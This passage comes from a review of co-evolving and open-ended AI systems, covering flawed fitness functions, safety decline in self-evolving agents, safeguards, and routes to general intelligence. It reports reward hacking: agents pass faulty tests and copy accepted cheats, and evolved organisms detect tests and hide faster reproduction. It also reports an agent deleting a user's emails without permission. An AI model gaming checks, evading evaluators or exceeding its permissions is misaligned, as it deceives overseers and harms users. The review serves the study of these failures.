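Flawed tests can also lead evolving systems away from what their designers wanted. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and checked only that the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, so the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and the others around it.

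Fixing one flaw in a scoring rule may expose another. Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, so some became tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how high their lowest block rose instead. Some evolved into long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

Language-model agents can exploit faulty tests too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, write code that passed the faulty test anyway. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated.

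### Drifting in a direction nobody selected against

In early experiments on evolving computer programs, the programs kept getting longer, and much of the added code did nothing. The fitness function measured only what a program did, so it didn't penalise length. Useless code also made random changes less likely to do harm. If only ten of a program's hundred lines affect what it does, a random change to one line has a one in ten chance of altering one of those ten, so the program's offspring usually work as well as it does. Over many generations, the programs became slow to run and hard to improve.

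Lehman and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an experiment where the mutation rate could evolve. Researchers expected this to improve the results, but the rate fell to zero because most mutations do harm in the short run, even though a population can't adapt without them.

In a language model, the unmeasured quality may be its willingness to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improve by changing their model's weights, their memory, their tools or their workflow. Only some of these agents co-evolve with their tasks. Absolute Zero does, and so does SEAgent, which learns to use a computer through tasks based on its recent failures. The memory and workflow comparisons in the table below used fixed tasks, so they show self-evolution but not co-evolution.

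All the self-trained models became less safe. When Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's method on two 7B models for 200 steps, their safety declined gradually, even though the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. SEAgent lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Safety also declined in systems whose weights stayed the same. One agent saved strategies in memory that it had developed over three rounds of software repair. Another system spent 20 rounds reorganising the steps a model used to write code. The table shows how each responded to requests for harmful code.

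| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both fixes were added instructions, one for the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and one for the workflow to consider safety when combining answers. Neither restored the original level. Extra safety training for one Absolute Zero model also helped only a little, raising its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

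The new workflow, which generated three answers and combined them, looked harmless, but the combining step favoured more detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only pretended to by printing a message. The cause is less clear for memory. The agent had no notes in the first test, so some of the drop might come from adding any long set of coding notes to the prompt.

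Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety, which had been stable, collapsed at round 60. Shao and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in seven leading models, but mainly by giving them memories written by people for the test. Those cases show that a misleading memory can change an agent's behaviour, but they don't show how often agents would form such a memory themselves.

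On average, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When they looked for new tools in software projects with hidden malicious code, even the best model refused only 7.3% of the projects. Instructing it to check for safety raised that to 69.0%. These figures show that the agents were careless with tools, but not that evolution made them worse, because there is no earlier baseline to compare them with.

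### Traits that help against rivals

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which small robots had to find food and avoid poison, and each could switch on a blue light. Some robots learned that blue meant food. Competing robots then evolved to light up beside the poison. In other runs, robots still lit up when they found food but drove behind it, which hid the light from the others.

Patching the simulator or the score wouldn't solve this, because both worked as intended. Changing what the robots gained from each other's success did change their behaviour. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, they evolved to signal where the food was.

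A trait can also exploit a flaw in the rivals themselves. In a 1997 student competition at noughts and crosses on an infinite board, one evolved player made moves extremely far away. When the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include these moves, they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

Whether a trait that evolves is unwanted depends on the designer's aim. In Tierra, a world of programs that copy themselves, some programs lost their copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. Tierra's designer, Tom Ray, had hoped for a varied ecology, so these parasites were a success, though they would be a failure in a system meant to breed useful software.

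Neither Vaid nor Shao and colleagues made language agents compete with each other, so their results don't show whether agents would learn to deceive by competing.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each had submitted. Every agent ran a released model whose weights never changed. The agents influenced each other but didn't train together, so this isn't co-evolution. The setup could become part of a co-evolving system if designers used accepted work to train later agents.

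In these teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. They cheated because they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same instruction, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not receive that instruction, 4 of 68 cheated.

Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat copied it.

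Agents may treat the record partly as permission to cheat and partly as a demonstration of how to do it. They copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted", which suggests they took the label as permission. But correct code always failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass it.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and the code had no labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were less effective once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

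The spread of cheating had limits. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. But when agents in another experiment stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments also began with a planted cheat, so they give little evidence of how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary use.

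### Does control limit creativity?

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that control and creativity are in tension. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents end up pursuing. In ordinary training, the reward usually follows directly from the designer's goal. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer can only guess which rewards will lead to useful inventions, and small changes to the starting conditions may have large effects much later.

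Ecoffet and colleagues use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and intelligence appeared without being the target. People's desires also differ from what selection favoured. For example, people use contraception and pursue art, justice and knowledge for their own sake. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value depends on this gap. A designer who closed it might lose what made the process worthwhile, but leaving it open would mean accepting agents with goals that nobody chose.

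The example is less reassuring than it seems, because people judge the outcome by values that the same process produced. A designer would judge from outside that process and might not share the values of the resulting agents.

Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the second, a central agency chooses their projects and restricts what they share, which is safer but seems likely to slow progress. The paper offers "few confident recommendations", and the evidence it cites from breeding and ecology is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great damage and failed to solve the problem they were meant to address.

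### Constraints that helped

Restricting the outcomes of a search does not always restrict discovery, and some constraints have made a search more productive. After Sims patched the physics bugs in his simulator, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that were physically realistic.

In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers searched for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk for each combination of how often its feet touched the ground. They thought it would be impossible to walk with no foot touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Other researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm only to push a box around. The search found ways for the arm to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart and wedged the box between them.

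These cases show that a constraint can lead to something new, but they don't show that the search found more overall. The gate on self-written Python problems gives better evidence of that, since solvers improved with it and collapsed without it, although one gated solver eventually ran short of new problems. Hughes and colleagues see a similar balance in Go, whose rules make the search for new strategies manageable but also confine it to one game.

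Removing broken problems or impossible physics avoids wasted effort, but requiring every step to resemble the goal, or something already familiar, can eliminate the stepping stones to a better solution. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Such a rule could easily have excluded solutions like walking on elbows.

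Sheth and colleagues also say that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They offer no experiment to support this, and the productive constraints cast doubt on whether the trade-off is always necessary. The conflict is more likely where dangerous results lie close to useful ones, as they may in biology.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark in which a search must find good solutions in one list of categories without ever finding good ones in a second, forbidden list. Running the search with and without the forbidden list would show how many permitted discoveries the restriction prevents.

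### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The table compares proposals for keeping open-ended or co-evolving systems under control. A dash means the paper makes no specific proposal of that kind.

| Safeguard | Hughes and colleagues | Sheth and colleagues | Zong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Results that people can understand | Readable reasoning and tools for inspecting models | Continuous monitoring and an auditable process |
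| Rollback | – | – | Return to a verified earlier state |
| Held-out evaluators | – | Repeated safety tests that change with the system | Evaluators kept separate, plus matches against older versions |
| Human intervention | People guide the search, and the system alerts them to important surprises | Simple monitors pass doubtful cases to stronger ones, and people can filter results | Set points where people can step in |

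None of the three papers tests its proposals, and Zong and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not concrete safeguards. Hughes and colleagues argue that auditability is also part of usefulness, since a system is no longer open-ended to people who can't learn from its results. They say that how to direct an open-ended system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but a third of the agents copied cheats it had rejected. An audit therefore has to keep rejected work away from other agents as well as catch cheats.

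Rollback would remove the cheat from the record. Vaid didn't test rollback directly, but did replace some agents with fresh ones that had only their predecessors' notes. On a new problem, 39% of these replacements cheated, close to the 32% among agents with no earlier exposure. The gradual decline in Absolute Zero's models would be harder to reverse, because no single step marks where the damage began. Rolling back far enough to restore safety could also undo much of what the models had learned.

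Shao and colleagues used held-out safety tests to detect declines that their agents' training didn't measure. But such tests lose their value if they influence which agents survive. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing when they met them. Some tasks sped up reproduction, and when Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, which let some of them pass. He succeeded by tracking each family line and removing organisms that reproduced faster than their ancestors in the normal environment.

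Human intervention has the least direct evidence. Sims and Krcah stepped in between runs, when nothing was at stake. Sheth and colleagues describe a less controlled case, in which an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask first, but the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its memory, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A rule stored only in an agent's memory can disappear when that memory changes, so people need a way to stop the agent that it can't alter.

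## Is co-evolution a route to general intelligence?

Some researchers hope that co-evolution will eventually produce general intelligence, which *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) roughly defines as AI that is at least as smart as people. So far, researchers have measured narrower abilities.

Most of the evidence that co-evolution produces general intelligence comes from testing systems on tasks that played no part in training, such as handmade mazes or mathematics tests. These tasks usually resemble the training tasks, although SPIRAL's models learned something about mathematics from simple games. A few experiments measure fast adaptation. For example, XLand's agents improved after half an hour of practice, and AdA improved within a few attempts. There is less evidence of discoveries that are new to people, and much of it comes from board games such as Go.

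Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) add in *Open-endedness* that people invent problems as well as solve them, and that definitions of intelligence based on problem solving leave this out. Most co-evolution experiments score only the solver. POET's count of new terrains is a partial exception, because it also scores the problems.

### The argument for co-evolution

The argument has three premises: fixed tasks and data run out, adaptive problem generation can replace them, and the resulting ability is general.

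The first claim has good support for tasks. Stanley and colleagues observed that most evolutionary algorithms converge or get stuck within a few days, and that even novelty search eventually stops finding interesting new ways to walk. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which may run short of high-quality text. They add that people seldom record how an idea developed, so even a huge collection of finished work would be a poor guide to making discoveries. They accept that an adequate dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance.

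In 2024 they also predicted that gains from training on more text alone would soon level off. Language models have improved greatly since then, but partly through reinforcement learning, so their progress doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

For the second premise, Stanley and colleagues use the example of trees and giraffes. Trees were a solution to the problem of survival, and they also created an opportunity for long-necked animals. Novelty search finds new solutions to an existing problem, but a fully open-ended system would also need to produce new problems.

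Clune proposes building an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn three things that people usually design: the structure of the network, the learning algorithm and the training environments. Clune's main argument is historical. Programmers first tried to write computer vision systems by hand, then designed the visual features and let a program learn how to combine them. Since about 2012, networks have learned the features too, and they work better. The alternative is for people to invent perhaps hundreds of components of intelligence and then make them work together, which Clune compares to the Apollo programme. Clune expected hand-built systems to be more useful in the short term, but thought an AI-generating algorithm was somewhat more likely to reach general intelligence first.

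The hardest part is deciding what to reward the environment generator for. Rewarding it for raising agents' scores on an intelligence test would fail early on because the agents would all score zero, as bacteria would on an IQ test. A test can also reward the wrong steps. Microwave ovens came from research on radar, and nobody would have invented them by rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster. Clune therefore thought that aiming at a target works only when the learner is fairly close to it. For more ambitious goals, Clune preferred a system that keeps inventing varied problems, but had not settled on how to reward it. Regret, learnability and models of what is interesting are partial answers, and each has failed in some settings.

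The third premise is the weakest. Stanley and colleagues imagine a system of evolving mazes and maze solvers running for a billion years. It might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots that could solve them, but the robots might be unable to do anything else. Clune similarly argues that no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the players' environment stays the same.

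Clune's remedy is a generator that could produce any possible learning environment. In an early test of such a generator, a neural network produced images to teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits, yet the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits. However, the generator was trained using the second network's results on a task chosen in advance, so the test didn't show that it could invent useful tasks. Clune also warns that there may be too many possible environments to search.

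### Must a superintelligence be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues make the stronger claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. They define a superhuman intelligence as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

The claim doesn't follow from these two definitions. A model with fixed weights that outperformed everyone at every task on a long list would be superhuman by the second definition. But Hughes and colleagues argue that today's language models aren't open-ended to an observer who can model their training data, because a fixed source eventually stops being novel. By the same reasoning, the superhuman model wouldn't be open-ended to such an observer either.

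If the list includes making discoveries indefinitely, as human science does, the claim follows only because it is already part of the definition of superhuman intelligence. The substantial claim is that no system could outperform people in every area without continuing to create and test new knowledge. This is plausible for scientific research, where each answer leads to new questions, but less obvious for translation or driving.

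Another difficulty is that open-endedness depends on the observer. If nobody could follow a superintelligence's discoveries, it would no longer be open-ended to people, though it would still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might still be open-ended to itself, but for safety they treat human observers as the ones that matter. Their claim therefore works better as a requirement for a superintelligence that people could use and oversee than as a requirement for every superintelligence.

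Even if the claim is true, co-evolution may not be necessary. Zong and colleagues describe open-endedness as a possible long-term outcome, not a particular kind of evolution. Hughes and colleagues take the scientific method as their model, and the laws of nature don't adapt to the scientists who study them.

### Gains and plateaus across published studies

Zong and colleagues found that co-evolution helps in most settings, based on a careful but narrow selection of papers. Every paper tested a system both with one part frozen and with that part evolving. If a paper had several baselines, Zong and colleagues chose the one that differed mainly in whether that part could evolve, even if another baseline was stronger.

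All comparisons were made within each paper, because scores from different benchmarks can't be added together. Suppose a solver's scores on four tests change by 6, 3, 1 and −2 points when the proposer is allowed to evolve. The average gain is 2 points, and scores improve on three of the four tests.

Comparing a co-evolving system with a version that has one part frozen isolates the effect of co-evolution better than comparing it with an unrelated method. But researchers who propose a co-evolving system have little reason to publish it if freezing one part works better, so the published results probably overstate how often co-evolution helps. The selection rules also don't require both versions to use the same amount of computing.

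The evidence for a plateau comes from learning curves, some of which Zong and colleagues read off published graphs. They rescaled each score, y(t), as a fraction of the best improvement in its run:

(y(t) − y(0)) / (best y − y(0))

They also rescaled each run to a length of 1, averaged the curves within each paper and gave every paper equal weight. R-Zero's 4B model had made 84% of its improvement by a third of the way through its run.

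The average curve flattens, so most of the improvement in a typical run comes early. The curve doesn't show how large the improvement was, because gains of one point and forty points are both scaled to 1, and it omits runs that never improved. Zong and colleagues don't describe comparable curves for systems with a frozen part, and ordinary training also tends to level off, so the plateau may have little to do with co-evolution. Still, the curves give no reason to expect current systems to keep improving if they simply run longer.

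These results also provide little evidence about general intelligence. Zong and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mainly measure an agent's final abilities within particular domains. They recommend testing whether gains carry over to unfamiliar partners and environments, and whether all the evolving parts improve.

### AlphaProof's practice problems

Training on generated problems helped Google DeepMind's AlphaProof do advanced mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof searches for proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. In its main training, it tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million, which a language model had produced by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.

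If a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can learn from attempting variants of it, such as simplified or more general versions, and then return to the original. For example, a simplified version of a problem about all whole numbers might cover only even ones.

The table shows the share of problems solved in each of two sets, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads and one from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU day is one day of computing on one TPU, a Google chip for machine learning.

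| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Longer search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Longer training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants added 14.6 points to the longer search's results on the Olympiad problems and 16.7 on the Putnam ones, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. Between the first two rows, search gained 4 to 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, search with 1,000 times as much computing would have gained about 12 points on the Olympiad problems and 13.5 on the Putnam ones. Search may have levelled off well before then, but a comparison with equal computing would be needed to show how much the variants helped.

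At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two to three days on variants of each. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things. On a set of past Olympiad problems, training on variants brought its success rate to 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

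Hubert and colleagues call this method test-time reinforcement learning, not co-evolution. Generating variants counts as co-evolution only if the solver's progress also changes which variants come next, as it does in Self-Guided Self-Play. AlphaProof supports the narrower claim that generated problems can help a learner reach a target it can't reach directly. AlphaProof had extensive mathematical training before it saw any variants, so it also fits Clune's view that aiming at a target works when the learner is already fairly close.

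### Starting from human knowledge

Much of the data for that training came from people. AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. The strongest current language models also began with human text. Much of a model's breadth may therefore be there before co-evolution starts, which is a serious objection to the idea that co-evolution produces general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner.

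Hughes and colleagues reply that earlier open-ended systems lacked a sense of which changes are meaningful and interesting to people, and that pretrained models supply it. Clune's emphasis has shifted in this direction. In 2019 he proposed an algorithm that would start from scratch, but Hughes and colleagues quote him from 2022 on the value of "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets".

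DiCode's useful game levels support this reply, but the near-identical foxes that Gemini bred show that a pretrained model can also narrow a search. Part of the objection still holds, because if a system starts with broad human knowledge, its final abilities don't show that co-evolution can create general intelligence. On present evidence, co-evolution is better at extending a capable model than at producing one from nothing.

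### The cost of copying evolution

Clune's strongest evidence for starting from nothing is a single case, natural evolution, which began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind, though Clune says it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Stanley and colleagues suggest that evolution may be easier to describe than a brain, but a short program can still take a very long time to run, as ATEP did even with simple two-legged walkers.

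Evolution's single known success in producing human intelligence is also weak evidence of how likely that outcome was, because people could only ask the question on a planet where it had happened, however many other planets evolution had failed on. Researchers hope to identify what made evolution creative and leave out the rest, but nobody yet knows which parts are necessary. Pretrained models may provide a shortcut, because they start with knowledge that biological and cultural evolution took a very long time to produce.

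### Limited worlds and uncheckable answers

A simulated world can also run out of new things for agents to learn, as AdA's did. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as a training environment, or generating worlds with models trained on video. Both would offer more variety than a fixed simulator, but would often make it harder to tell whether an agent had succeeded.

AlphaProof shows how much a reliable check helps. When the language model mistranslated a problem, the result was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, so even mistakes provided useful practice. R-Zero had no check this reliable. Many tasks a general intelligence would have to handle, such as giving good advice or choosing a worthwhile research question, have no checker comparable to Lean.

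Wu, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026). They find that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. They list the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints.

Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematicians also create new concepts and judge which are interesting. AI has advanced well beyond Olympiad problems since AlphaProof's 2024 results. But a laboratory's success in research mathematics is evidence for co-evolution only if it reports that the model trained with problems, opponents or judges that adapted to the model.
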